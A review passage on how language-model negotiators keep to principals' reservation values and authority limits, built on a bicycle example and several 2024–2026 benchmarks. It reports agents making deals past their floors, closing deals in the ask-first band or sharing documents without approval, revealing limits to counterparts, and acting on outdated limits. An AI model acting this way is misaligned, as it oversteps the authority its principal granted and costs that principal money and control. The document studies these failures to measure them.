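# How well language-model negotiators keep to their reservation values and authority limits

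## Reservation values, authority limits and how a model is given them

A language-model negotiator is a program that bargains for a person or firm, its principal, by reading and writing text. The counterpart is the other side, which may be a person, an ordinary program or another model. Before bargaining starts, the principal gives the negotiator a mandate, which is the full set of instructions and limits covering what to sell or buy, what to aim for, and which terms it may not agree to. A model's mandate is often just a few sentences at the top of the text it reads. A mandate that exists only in that form is a prompt mandate.

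Companies already use software to negotiate real contracts. By 2021, Walmart was a customer of Pactum, a firm that sells negotiating systems. Fortune (2021) described the target of these systems as the "long tail" of supplier contracts, each too small to justify much of a human negotiator's time. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Pactum's language-model agents now work on such contracts across thousands of Walmart's suppliers. In *Indirect procurement Run autonomously*, which is undated advertising copy, Pactum claims more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations for the manufacturer Honeywell. Individual sellers can also use such software. A system called FishBargain haggles for them on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace.

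The best public account of full delegation is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic had Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, then turned each person's answers into a system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads first) for their agent. The agents traded for a week. In the run that counted, they closed 186 deals for real goods without asking their owners to approve any of them. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think real deployments should work this way. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), from Cognizant, a consultancy that builds agent software, states that people do not yet trust agents to negotiate binding prices for them.

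### The bicycle example

Suppose an owner lists a bicycle at $600 and leaves the selling to a model. The model may accept $500 or more on its own. It must ask the owner about any offer between $420 and $499, and it must never go below $420.

The $420 is the owner's reservation value, or reservation price, meaning the worst terms the owner would accept rather than have no deal. It usually depends on what the owner would do without a deal. If a dealer would take the bicycle tomorrow for $420, the owner has no reason to sell it to a stranger today for $400. A buyer's reservation value is the most the buyer would pay.

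The $500, by contrast, is an authority limit, the point beyond which the negotiator may not commit the principal without asking. Prices from $420 to $499 form the ask-first band. The owner would rather sell at $450 than not sell at all, but may still want a say for reasons the model can't know without asking. For example, a friend may have mentioned $470, or the listing may have gone up yesterday and a better offer could easily come.

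Buyer A will pay up to $550 and Buyer B up to $380, but neither tells the owner. Let *s* be the seller's reservation value and *b* the buyer's. If *b* is at least *s*, any price from *s* to *b* is acceptable to both sides, and this range is called the zone of possible agreement. With Buyer A the zone runs from $420 to $550, which leaves $130 to divide. With Buyer B there is no zone, because B's limit is $40 below the owner's, so this is a no-deal case and the right result is to walk away.

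The payoffs take one subtraction each. If the bicycle sells at a price *p*:

- the seller's utility is *p* − *s*
- the buyer's utility is *b* − *p*
- with no deal, both utilities are zero

A party's utility is also called its surplus, the amount by which the agreed terms are better for it than its reservation value. The two utilities always add up to *b* − *s*, so the price only determines how the parties split that total.

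| Sale | Owner's utility | Buyer's utility | Under the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A at $520 | +$100 | +$30 | The model may accept alone |
| Buyer A at $450 | +$30 | +$100 | Only with the owner's approval |
| Buyer A at $410 | −$10 | +$140 | Never |
| Buyer B at $380 | −$40 | $0 | Never |

Buyer B will not knowingly pay more than $380, so any sale within that limit leaves the owner at least $40 worse off than no sale. A higher price would only shift part of the loss to B. At $400, each side would lose $20.

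*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule from economics for such games, individual rationality, which a negotiator satisfies if it never accepts a price that gives it negative utility. For the owner, that means never selling for less than $420. The paper's formal version sets the payoff of an agreement past the reservation price at minus infinity, so no run of good sales can make up for one forbidden sale. This is harsher than the subtraction above and suits a hard limit, but the subtraction is still worth keeping because it shows the owner whether a mistake cost ten dollars or two hundred.

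"Rational" here means only "no worse off than walking away", so a model that refused every offer would satisfy the rule without ever selling the bicycle. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), a benchmark for agents that negotiate on a person's behalf, includes a scripted "hardball" negotiator that never concedes. It broke no limits, but it reached agreement in only 3% of scenarios. Breach counts should therefore be reported together with deal counts.

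No-deal cases avoid this difficulty, because any agreement breaks at least one side's limit and the right number of deals is therefore zero. Bergemann and colleagues included 200 of them among the 600 listings their models bargained over. The models could not tell from the listing which kind they had, just as the bicycle model cannot tell Buyer B from Buyer A when the first message arrives. A buyer who claims to have only $380 may be telling the truth or bluffing.

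When a deal is possible, researchers also measure how much of the surplus the negotiator won. Bergemann and colleagues use the share of the total surplus. At $500 the owner gets $80 of the $130, or about 62%. Liu instead divides the negotiator's surplus by the most that an agent that kept to its mandate could have won in that scenario. If the best price available from Buyer A were $540, the same sale would score 67%, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

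A model can also keep to its floor and still bargain badly. In Project Deal, the same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated for the seller and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. A floor of $30 would have permitted both sales.

### One turn of the negotiation

During such a negotiation, the model's only memory of what has happened is the text it is given. At each turn, the surrounding software assembles this text into one document and passes it to the model, which writes a continuation.

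At the top stand the instructions. For the bicycle, in wording close to that of Liu's prompts, the part that matters would read:

> You may accept $500 or more without checking with me. From $420 to $499, ask me first. Never sell for less than $420.

The prompt surrounds those lines with a description of the bicycle, whatever the model needs to know about the owner, and a list of permitted actions. In Liu's benchmark the model can propose an amount, accept or reject the standing offer, share a document, ask the principal a private question, escalate to a supervisor, or end the talks. Every offer and message so far appears below the instructions. Suppose the last one is Buyer A's offer of $410 in cash, with collection within the hour.

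The model's output is also text, in a fixed format. Liu's models write a single structured reply with room for private reasoning, a message to the counterpart and one action. Bergemann and colleagues' models write reasoning that the counterpart never sees, followed by up to three tool calls, which are commands that the surrounding software carries out. Both designs separate messages from commitments because, in a free-form chat, "$410 might work" could be an offer, a hypothetical or politeness, and a researcher would have to decide which it was each time to count breaches.

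Accepting an offer and making one are both binding actions, meaning steps that commit the principal. In Liu's protocol, a proposal binds as soon as the counterpart agrees to it, so a model that offers the bicycle at $410 takes the same risk as one that accepts $410.

To refuse this sale, the model has to do several things correctly as it writes its reply. It has to use the $420 from the top of the text. It has to read the offer as $410, which is easy here but harder when the buyer offers $430 less $20 for the missing lock. It has to compare the two numbers in the right direction, since the lower figure would be the better one for a buying agent. Then it has to write an action that matches the comparison. A model could reason correctly that $410 is too low and still write an acceptance two lines later, and the acceptance would count.

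Bergemann and colleagues spell these steps out in their prompt as a mandatory decision process (identify, recall, calculate, decide). This is sensible advice, but their description of the simulator includes nothing to make the model follow it. Their specification of the offer command requires only that the price be positive. An acceptance ends the negotiation at whatever price is on the table, and the simulator works out each side's utility afterwards, so an acceptance at $4 would go through even with a $420 floor in the prompt.

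Ordinary software could compare each binding action with the mandate before it takes effect. A mandate in the prompt doesn't provide this check by itself, but commercial systems often include one. Liang and Xu write that procurement agents in production have supports such as approval rules, cost databases, escalation procedures and human sign-off, all of which they deliberately left out to see what the models would do unaided. Their weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in about a fifth of negotiations, and their strongest accepted none. Fewer of those contracts would take effect at a firm with decent approval rules.

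The text also gets longer as the negotiation goes on. Bergemann and colleagues put the opening instructions at about 2,500 tokens (the word-sized pieces in which models read text) and each further round at about 1,100. After ten rounds, the most they allow, the history is more than four times as long as the instructions, and some of it is the counterpart's attempts at persuasion. The limit itself can also change. In 30% of Liu's situations, the principal tightens the reservation value at the third turn, so the text then contains both the old limit and the new one, and the model has to follow the new one.

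### What counts as a failure

Liu sorts failures by the duties that a human agent owes under agency law, which governs people who act for others. Three of those duties apply directly to the bicycle example: loyalty, obedience to the authority actually granted, and confidentiality.

A breach of loyalty, in Liu's terms, is an agreement worse than the principal's current reservation value. For example, the model sells to Buyer A for $410, or to Buyer B for anything B would pay. Bergemann and colleagues record the same event as a violation of individual rationality. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar case with real money, in which employees goaded a Claude-run shop in the company's office into selling them goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. A shop's cost price only roughly approximates its reservation value, but a shopkeeper with a firm reservation value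 would not have made those sales.

Exceeding authority is harder to detect. Suppose the model accepts $450 from Buyer A without asking the owner. The owner is $30 better off than with no sale, so only the record of whether the model asked can reveal the breach. A test that gives its models a single limit, as the one by Bergemann and colleagues does, cannot detect it. Liu counts any agreement inside the ask-first band as an authority breach unless an earlier approval covers it. His simulated principal approves every offer at or above the reservation value, and asking takes one turn, so a model that didn't ask would often have ended up with the same price if it had. It is still a breach, because the owner had kept that decision and a real owner might have said no.

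The remaining failure is disclosing the reservation value, which breaks no rule about price. The model tells Buyer A that $420 is the lowest it can take. Buyer A offers $420 and refuses to go higher, the model asks the owner, and the owner approves. The owner gets no surplus, although Buyer A would have paid up to $550 for the bicycle. Liu's scripted counterpart behaves the same way. Once the agent discloses its reservation value, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and does not move from it.

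A seller whose limit is $420 also states that number when proposing it as a price, so a measure of disclosure has to define what counts as giving the limit away. Liu scores a disclosure when the figure appears in the same sentence as language about limits or authority and does not merely repeat the counterpart's standing offer. If the seller tells the buyer that $500 would settle the matter at once, Liu tallies this separately and does not count it as a breach, though the counterpart in his benchmark exploits it too. His measure also leaves out what a buyer could infer from the offers alone, for example when a seller's price drops by smaller and smaller steps towards $420.

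Evaluations that examine only the price can easily overlook a negotiator revealing its limit. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate a correct no-deal outcome with a negotiation over a used laptop. The seller says it cannot go below $1,100, the buyer says it cannot go above $850, and the buyer quits. Both get zero utility, which is the rational result, but both have also revealed their exact limits. If the buyer had been willing to pay $1,400, it could have used the seller's disclosure to hold out for $1,100 and keep the whole $300 between their limits.

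## Accepting deals beyond the reservation value

The clearest breach of a mandate is a deal on the wrong side of the reservation value, like the bicycle sold at $410 against a floor of $420. Measured rates of such deals range from zero to more than a third, and differences between models explain only part of this range. Three of the studies tested GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in 2024. As a buyer with a spending limit, it overspent in 0.36% of negotiations. When it negotiated supply contracts with a copy of itself, 36.2% of the deals left one side with a loss. In 1,800 price negotiations against a scripted counterpart, it never broke its limit.

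Before these tests, *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson et al., 2024) used negotiation to evaluate models, and *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia et al., 2024) built a bargaining benchmark on Amazon price histories.

### A spending limit and a list price

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of 50 consumer products (cars, electronics and property) at five levels of buyer's budget. Every model faced every other model and itself, as both buyer and seller, which gave 2,250 negotiations per model in each role, with a maximum of 30 rounds each. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the budget. The seller's prompt forbade selling below cost, and the buyer's prompt forbade exceeding the budget "under any circumstances". These two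 limits serve as the reservation values for counting breaches.

A Toyota Camry from the dataset shows how the budget levels work. It retails at $26,995, and the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate its wholesale cost at $21,596. An error in this estimate matters little here because the seller's limit is the number in its prompt.

| Budget level | Rule | Buyer's limit for the Camry | Prices that suit both sides |
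|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| Retail | retail price | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Mid | halfway between retail and wholesale | $24,295.50 | $21,596 to $24,295.50 |
| Wholesale | wholesale cost | $21,596 | $21,596 only |
| Low | 0.8 × wholesale | $17,276.80 | none |

With the low budget, no price is acceptable to both sides, and a sale at $19,000 breaks both limits. A deal is also unlikely with the wholesale budget, because a seller who wants any profit won't go down to the most the buyer can pay. So the buyer should usually walk away in two-fifths of the negotiations.

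Zhu and colleagues report these breach rates, as a percentage of all the negotiations a model attempted in that role:

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
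| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

No buyer broke its limit at the retail or high budget, but this shows little about restraint, because a buyer at those levels would have to pay more than the retail price to overspend. Some buyers with high budgets did pay above retail, which is a poor deal but within the limit. All the buyers' breaches came from the three lower budgets, so the average over all five levels understates how often buyers overspent at those three. Qwen2.5-7B's overall breach rate of 11.76% is equivalent to about 19.6% across the three lower levels.

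This may also explain a discrepancy in the paper. According to the text, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B both go over budget in more than 10% "of all cases", but the table lists only 6.25% for GPT-3.5. Calculated over just the three lower budgets, 6.25% becomes 10.4%. This explanation is a guess, and the paper's wording counts against it. Only the table's figure fits the published formula, so it is safer to use.

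Sellers sold below cost mainly at the low budget level, where Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of negotiations. The o4-mini model sold below cost only at that level, so its overall rate of 0.31% amounts to about seven sales in 450 low-budget negotiations, or roughly 1.6%.

Seven of the nine models broke the buyer's limit more often than the seller's, although the buyer's prompt states its limit three times and the seller's prompt states it once. The most likely reason is that talks begin around the retail price, which is well above the seller's floor and, in three of the five settings, already above the buyer's ceiling. A seller can therefore accept the opening price without breaking its limit, but in those three settings a buyer has to bring the price down or leave.

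### How far to trust these counts

The negotiators in this experiment write only ordinary messages and have no command for accepting an offer, so two further copies of GPT-4o read the dialogue. One reads the latest pair of messages and classifies the buyer's reply as acceptance, rejection or continued bargaining. The other extracts the price from the seller's message, or returns nothing if it finds no clear price.

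That arrangement can record a breach that never happened or miss a real one. Suppose the Camry buyer has the mid budget of $24,295.50 and the seller is asking $25,000. The buyer offers $24,000, the seller replies "Deal, come by tomorrow", and the buyer thanks it. The seller's last message contains no price, so if the software falls back on the last price the seller named, it records a $25,000 purchase and a false breach. The price reader is also instructed to ignore extras such as warranties, so a buyer who agrees to pay $24,000 for the car plus $1,200 for a warranty counts as compliant despite going $904.50 over budget.

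Errors like these would have to be very common to change the conclusion for Qwen2.5-7B, which had around 265 overspent purchases, but they could matter among the better models. The gap between GPT-4o-mini at 0.36% and o4-mini at 2.98% is only about 60 negotiations in 2,250, so misreading one model's way of closing a deal might account for much of it. The ranking in the upper half of the table therefore deserves little weight.

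Liang and Xu also used a model to extract the final terms of their supply contracts, but they checked its output by running a second model, from a different company, on a sample of 300 negotiations. The two models agreed every time on whether there was a deal, and they agreed on the payment in all but one of 276 deals. Zhu and colleagues describe no comparable check.

The one disagreement Liang and Xu found arose because GPT-4o-mini had written a price per unit in the field meant for the total payment. The researchers searched all the contracts, found four such cases, and corrected them by multiplying the unit price by the quantity. In a live purchasing system that used the field as written, a seller would have shipped forty units for the price of one.

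### When the model has to work out the limit

In the bicycle and Camry examples, the limit is a number in the prompt. The limit is harder to find in Liang and Xu's supply contracts, where the parties agree on a quantity and a total payment. A unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer resells it for $60. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and only the buyer knows which average applies. Each prompt contains the profit formula and the rule that the model cannot accept a contract with negative profit. Neither prompt gives the payment at which profit reaches zero, which changes with the quantity.

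For the seller the calculation is one multiplication, since 45 units cost $1,350. The buyer needs an expected value. If a low-demand buyer orders 40 units, demand will fall short of 40 about half the time and leave stock unsold. In the other half, demand exceeds 40, but the buyer has no more to sell. Average sales are therefore below 40. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an order of exactly μ units sells on average

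μ − σ/√(2π) = 40 − 10 × 0.399 ≈ 36.01 units,

which brings in about $2,160.63. That figure is the buyer's reservation value for a 40-unit order.

One model playing this buyer proposed 40 units for $2,400 and described the result in its private reasoning as leaving a small profit, but it was a loss of $239.37. The error goes beyond failing to average over possible sales, because even selling all 40 units would bring in only $2,400, leaving zero profit. Another model, playing a seller, offered 45 units for $900 and assured the buyer that this covered its costs. It lost $450, which it could have avoided without any probability calculation.

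In the main experiment, each model negotiated against a copy of itself 240 times. The 2,160 negotiations produced 2,136 deals, of which 138 (6.5%) gave at least one side a negative expected profit. The rate was 19.2% in the weakest tier, but it varied widely among that tier's models, from 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B to 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. In the middle tier, Qwen3-32B had a rate of 1.7%. The other five models, including all three flagships, made no such deals.

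Buyers who paid more than their expected revenue account for 109 of the 138 bad deals, and sellers who went below cost account for the other 29. This is consistent with buyers having the harder calculation. Low-demand buyers, who had thinner margins, also took losses more often than high-demand buyers (6.3% against 3.9%), which fits the same explanation. But difficulty cannot explain all the losses, because Qwen2.5-14B sold at a loss in 10.0% of its deals even though its check as a seller only required multiplying by 30.

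Liang and Xu suggest that a model may accept a deal beyond its reservation value because it miscalculated, never compared the result with the rule, or ignored the rule. They lean towards the second explanation. The principal bears the same loss in all three cases.

The study's results differ most between reasoning models, which write out private working before they answer, and the others. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two non-reasoning models of the nine, produced nearly all the bad deals. The reply format may have made this worse. It asks for the action, quantity, payment and public message before the private reasoning. Because a model produces its text in order, one with no separate reasoning stage would have committed to its numbers before writing any reasoning. That reasoning could then only justify a contract already written, which is roughly what the two examples look like.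 The study did not vary the order of the fields, so this remains a conjecture, though it would be easy to test.

The two non-reasoning models are also the oldest in the set, as Liang and Xu acknowledge, so the effects of age and lack of reasoning are hard to separate. Their additional experiment on reasoning effort doesn't settle the question. More reasoning effort shortened GPT-5.2's negotiations, but it could not have reduced the model's loss-making deals because there were none. In a comparison of Qwen3 models, reliability rose steadily with size.

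The flagships' clean record comes from negotiating with copies of themselves. When Liang and Xu paired flagships from different companies in 1,440 negotiations, three deals lost money for one side. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three, out of 480 deals in which it sold. That is a rate of about 0.6%, up from zero when the same model faced copies of itself.

### Forbidden offers and forbidden deals

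In both examples above, the losing side proposed the contract itself. The prompt's rule covers accepting, so read literally, it could be said that neither model broke it. The loss is the same either way, but a study that looks only at finished deals misses every offer beyond the reservation value that the counterpart turned down.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test called TERMS-Bench, described in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. The tested model negotiates against a program that has fixed rules for accepting, countering and walking away, and a language model only puts the program's decisions into words. The tested model gets a reservation price and, at each turn, may offer a price, accept the program's last offer or reject it and leave. Zhang and colleagues ran each of 13 models through the same 1,800 negotiations, 600 of which were no-deal cases.

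The program never makes or accepts an offer past its own reservation value, so every sale in a no-deal case is a large failure by the tested model. Suppose the program plays Buyer B, who will pay at most $380 for the bicycle, and the model's floor is $420. If the model offers to sell for $400, it has broken its mandate, but the program will refuse. A sale can happen only if the model comes down to $380 or below, at least $40 under its floor.

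| Model | Negotiations with a critical violation | Deals closed in the 600 no-deal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.06% (about 37) | 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.50% (27) | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.33% (24) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.61% (11) | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.06% each (1 each) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-4o-mini | 0.00% | 0 |

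A "critical violation" here means an offer or acceptance past the reservation value, a price outside the range the benchmark allows, or an invalid action, so the percentages are upper limits on breaches of the reservation value. At least some of GLM-5.1's violations are such breaches, because Zhang and colleagues single it out as a model that went past its reservation value in no-deal cases. It closed no deals in those cases, so the program must have rejected any offers GLM-5.1 made past its reservation value.

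The column of closed deals covers only no-deal cases, but a model can also break its limit where a good deal exists, for instance by selling the bicycle to Buyer A for $410. The table would count such a sale only among the critical violations. So one bad sale in 7,800 no-deal cases does not imply only one in all 23,400 negotiations.

For a principal, the offer count is the more informative of the two, because most counterparts are not programs that reject every deal that is bad for them. Buyer A would accept $410 at once, and a careless model playing Buyer B might well accept $400. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the seller has to name or confirm a below-cost price before the buyer can agree to it, and the results leave out any such price that the buyer rejected. Their below-cost rates therefore understate how often the sellers offered to sell at a loss.

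GLM-5.1 also shows that hard bargaining and keeping to a limit are different skills. When it reached a deal in a negotiation where one was possible, it took 72% of the available surplus on average, the highest share of any model. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro took only 52% but kept to its limit when no mutually acceptable deal existed. A principal who chose the model that got the best prices would have chosen GLM-5.1, one of the three models that broke the rules most often.

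A scripted negotiator also had no violations. Each of its offers moved 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation value, so it could not cross that limit. It closed 99.9% of the feasible deals and took a larger share of the surplus than GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini's zero needs a caveat because the model reached agreement in only 52.2% of the negotiations where a deal was possible, while every other model reached at least 95%. Like the hardball negotiator in Liu's benchmark, it kept its limit but missed many good deals. The results for negotiations where no deal was possible need similar caution for all the models, because a model that keeps making offers until the rounds run out scores the same zero as one that recognises that no deal is possible and leaves. Zhang and colleagues track explicit exits separately and found that their frequency varies considerably between models.

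### Why one model's rate ranges from 0% to 36%

Since GPT-4o-mini appears in all three studies, its results are a convenient place to look for causes.

| Task | Form of the limit | GPT-4o-mini's result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods, as buyer (Zhu and colleagues) | One number | Over budget in 0.36% of negotiations |
| Consumer goods, as seller (Zhu and colleagues) | One number | Below cost in 1.79% of negotiations |
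| Single price, scripted counterpart (Zhang and colleagues) | One number | No violations in 1,800 negotiations |
| Merchant with costs and overheads (Zhang and colleagues) | Depends on several numbers | 32.6% of closes lost money |
| Supply contract (Liang and Xu) | Depends on quantity and demand | 36.2% of deals lost money for one side |

The fourth row comes from an extension of TERMS-Bench with 192 scenarios, in which the negotiator's profit depends on more than the price. A merchant who buys *n* units at price *p* earns *n*(*v* − *p* − *c*) − *h*, where *v* is the resale value of a unit, *c* the cost of delivering it and *h* a fixed overhead. If the merchant buys 30 units that resell for $40 each, with delivery at $6 per unit and an overhead of $120, the break-even price is 40 − 6 − 120/30 = $30. Accepting a supplier's offer of $32 would lose $60 on the order, even though each unit leaves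 a $2 margin before overhead.

The need for arithmetic is the best-supported explanation for why the rates differ. The model is the same, and the two tasks that require a calculation produced similar rates even though different teams designed them. The comparison is loose because a loss in the merchant task is not quite the same as a breach of a stated limit, but the change from 0.00% to about a third is far too large for differing definitions to explain.

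A model can easily compare an offer with a limit such as "Never sell below $420", but "Never accept a contract that loses money" requires a calculation whose result nobody has checked. When a firm can do that calculation itself and put the answer in the prompt, it removes the step at which GPT-4o-mini failed most often. This is harder for a contract with variable quantities, because the limit is then a schedule of numbers instead of one.

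Model strength matters most on those tasks. Where the limit is a single number, stronger models are not reliably better at keeping to it. In the consumer study, the reasoning models o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 all overspent more often as buyers than GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which are not reasoning models. Zhu and colleagues report that better negotiators had fewer problems overall, with a correlation of −0.67 between bargaining skill and a combined index of four kinds of failure. But they tested only six models, and with so few, a correlation of this size would occur by chance roughly one time in seven. The index also includes deadlocked talks and overpayment, so it is weak evidence about breaches. In TERMS-Bench, GLM-5.1 and Grok 4.20 broke rules that several lower-scoring models kept.

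A test's headline figure also depends on the share of its negotiations in which no deal could suit both sides. In the supply-contract game, a unit costs $30 and resells for $60, so every order can be profitable for both sides, and each loss was avoidable without giving up the deal. No acceptable deal existed in a fifth of the negotiations in the consumer study and a third of those in TERMS-Bench. This share doesn't seem to be the main cause of the differences between the tests, because TERMS-Bench has the largest share but by far the fewest bad deals.

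The difference in counterparts probably explains that. When two language models negotiate and the buyer's budget is below the seller's floor, either may give way, or they may meet in the middle. The Camry buyer with a $17,276.80 budget and the seller with a $21,596 floor are $4,319.20 apart, and a sale at $19,500 needs each to give up only about half of that. Against the scripted counterpart, the tested model has to concede the whole gap to close a deal. A model's closed-deal rate will therefore look better against a disciplined counterpart than against a fallible one. Even the scripted counterpart didn't push the models equally hard in every negotiation, and the effect of deliberate pressure is a separate question.

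Structured commands seem to matter less than one might expect. The supply-contract models had them and still accepted many loss-making contracts. Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment with numerical offers and no messages. Agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the pairs' share of the best possible joint profit fell from 95.4% to 92.8% overall and from 91.0% to 87.7% for the weakest tier. These figures are not breach rates, but they don't suggest that persuasive messages had led the models into bad contracts.

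The models' settings may have contributed too. Liang and Xu left the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, at its usual value of 1. Zhang and colleagues set it to zero and turned reasoning up as far as each model allowed, so their figures describe models at their most careful. A firm that uses a model's default settings has no particular reason to expect the same results.

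The studies also calculate their rates differently, with Zhu and colleagues dividing by all negotiations and Liang and Xu dividing by completed deals. This makes little difference for the supply contracts, because nearly all the talks ended in agreement. The weakest tier's rate is 19.2% of deals, or about 18.6% of attempts. It matters more that Liang and Xu use the same model on both sides and count a deal as bad if either side lost money, so each negotiation has two chances to be counted as bad. A firm usually delegates only one side. In the weakest tier, the buyer lost money in 15.1% of deals and the seller in 4.2%, so 4.2% is the better starting estimate for a firm that wants a model only to sell.

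## Exceeding the authority to concede

Zhu and colleagues, Liang and Xu, and Zhang and colleagues each gave their negotiators a single limit, but the bicycle owner set two limits, the $420 floor and the $500 limit on authority.

Suppose offers of $510, $450 and $400 arrive on different days. The model has to compare each one with both numbers to determine what it may do next.

| Offer | Accept at once | Ask the owner | Refuse or make a counter-offer |
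|---|---|---|---|
| $510 | Allowed | Allowed, but the owner had delegated this decision | Allowed, at the risk of losing the buyer |
| $450 | Breach of the authority limit | Correct | Allowed while a better price seems possible |
| $400 | Breach of the reservation value | Useful only if the owner might lower the floor | Correct |

The owner's approval is enough to permit a $450 sale, but a $400 sale would also require the owner to lower the floor, which amounts to a new mandate.

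Accepting $450 without asking the owner is a breach even if the owner would have said yes. An owner might approve nine such sales out of ten, but the model can't tell from the chat which one the owner would refuse, so the owner can reliably refuse it only if the model asks every time.

### A benchmark with a principal who can be asked

To detect this kind of breach, a test needs a principal who can answer questions. Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, includes one. It has 252 situations from 18 kinds of everyday negotiation. In thirteen of these kinds the counterpart is an institution, such as a hospital, an airline or a landlord, and in the other five it is another person, such as a buyer of a used item. Each situation has seven versions that differ in how the counterpart behaves, for 1,764 scenarios in total.

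One of them concerns a man called Ethan, who has a $5,450 hospital bill. His model may settle for $2,650 or less on its own, must ask him about anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and must never agree to more than $3,600. Because Ethan is paying, his authority limit is the lower number, unlike in the bicycle sale. He also wants the model to ask before it shares his pay stubs and never to mention an inheritance.

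In the example, the hospital opens at $4,950. The model also has a copy of the hospital's assistance policy, which promises a 55% reduction to patients who can document an income below a threshold. The reduction would bring the bill down to $2,452.50. The model could accept that price on its own, but it needs Ethan's approval to share the pay stubs that would prove his income.

The counterpart is a program whose offers depend only on the model's formal actions and on any disclosures the software detects in the model's messages. The model has at most ten turns. The simulated principal grants or withholds consent when the model asks for it. Fixed rules then identify breaches from the log of each negotiation, so no language model has to judge whether an agreement had approval.

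Liu tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of the scenarios each. His main measure, faithful success, combines loyalty, authority and confidentiality. The hardball program broke no duty but scored only 13%, because avoiding breaches isn't enough to pass. The table shows eight of the models and three of the simple programs he ran for comparison. All figures are percentages of scenarios.

| Negotiator | Deals past the limit | Unapproved deals in the ask-first band, or unapproved document sharing | All deals | Faithful success |
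|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1 | 10 | 82 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 4 | 74 | 50 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 1 | 2 | 70 | 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 13 | 53 | 38 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 6 | 23 | 51 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26 | 9 | 35 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13 | 19 | 40 | 6 |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 3 | 20 | 44 | 6 |
| Careful program | 0 | 0 | 82 | 92 |
| Program with a fixed 30% concession | 0 | 16 | 18 | 13 |
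| Program that accepts the first offer | 99 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The 17 models made deals past their reservation values in 1% to 26% of negotiations, with a median of 3%. They exceeded their authority, by making deals or sharing documents without approval, in 2% to 23% of negotiations, with a median of 12%. Fifteen of the 17 exceeded their authority more often than they went past their reservation values. Some of the authority breaches were shared documents, so the rate for unapproved price concessions alone is somewhat lower.

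Qwen3.5-0.8B is one of the two exceptions, but its 9% authority figure doesn't mean that it was more careful to ask first than the others. A deal past the limit counts as a loyalty breach, so a model that skips the ask-first band and concedes past the limit gets a low authority figure. The program that accepts the first offer is the extreme case, with 99% loyalty breaches and 1% authority breaches.

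By contrast, the fixed-concession program never went past its reservation value, but it exceeded its authority in 16% of scenarios and closed deals in only 18%, so probably almost every deal it made lacked approval. Zhang and colleagues' scripted negotiator, which also conceded 30% at a time, had no violations because their test contained no authority limit.

The careful program acts only on what the negotiation reveals, so its 92% shows that most of the scenarios are solvable. But it also relies on knowing how the benchmark names its documents, help that a model doesn't have, so the 17-point gap between it and the best model is probably slightly inflated.

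### Agreements that look acceptable

The 17 models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% of those agreements broke at least one duty. The share ranged from 18% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B to 96% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Many of the breaches involved disclosure rather than price, since models told the counterpart their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

Of the agreements that broke a duty, 29% still left the principal better off than the reservation value. A firm that reviewed only the final prices would approve all of these. It would still get a fair idea of which model to use, because models that closed more deals also tended to have higher faithful success (a rank correlation of 0.90), but it would learn much less about whether a given deal followed its instructions.

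### When the limit changes partway through

The principal tightens the limit in 30% of situations. Of the agreements reached after that change, 15% violated the new limit, including 13% that still satisfied the old one. In the bicycle example, this second kind of violation would occur if the owner raised the floor to $470 at the third turn and the model then sold for $440.

Many of these sales probably happened because the model was still working from the old number. The 13% doesn't prove this, because a model that had read the update and then conceded slightly too much would also end up between $420 and $470, and the log would look the same.

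Roughly 8% of all agreements exceeded the limit in force, a figure calculated from the rounded rates of the individual models. The rate after a limit was tightened is nearly twice that, even though the 8% includes the tightened cases. So changing a limit during a negotiation seems to cause breaches that would not have happened under the original limit. A principal who expects to change the limit should expect some deals at the old one.

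### How far these rates carry over

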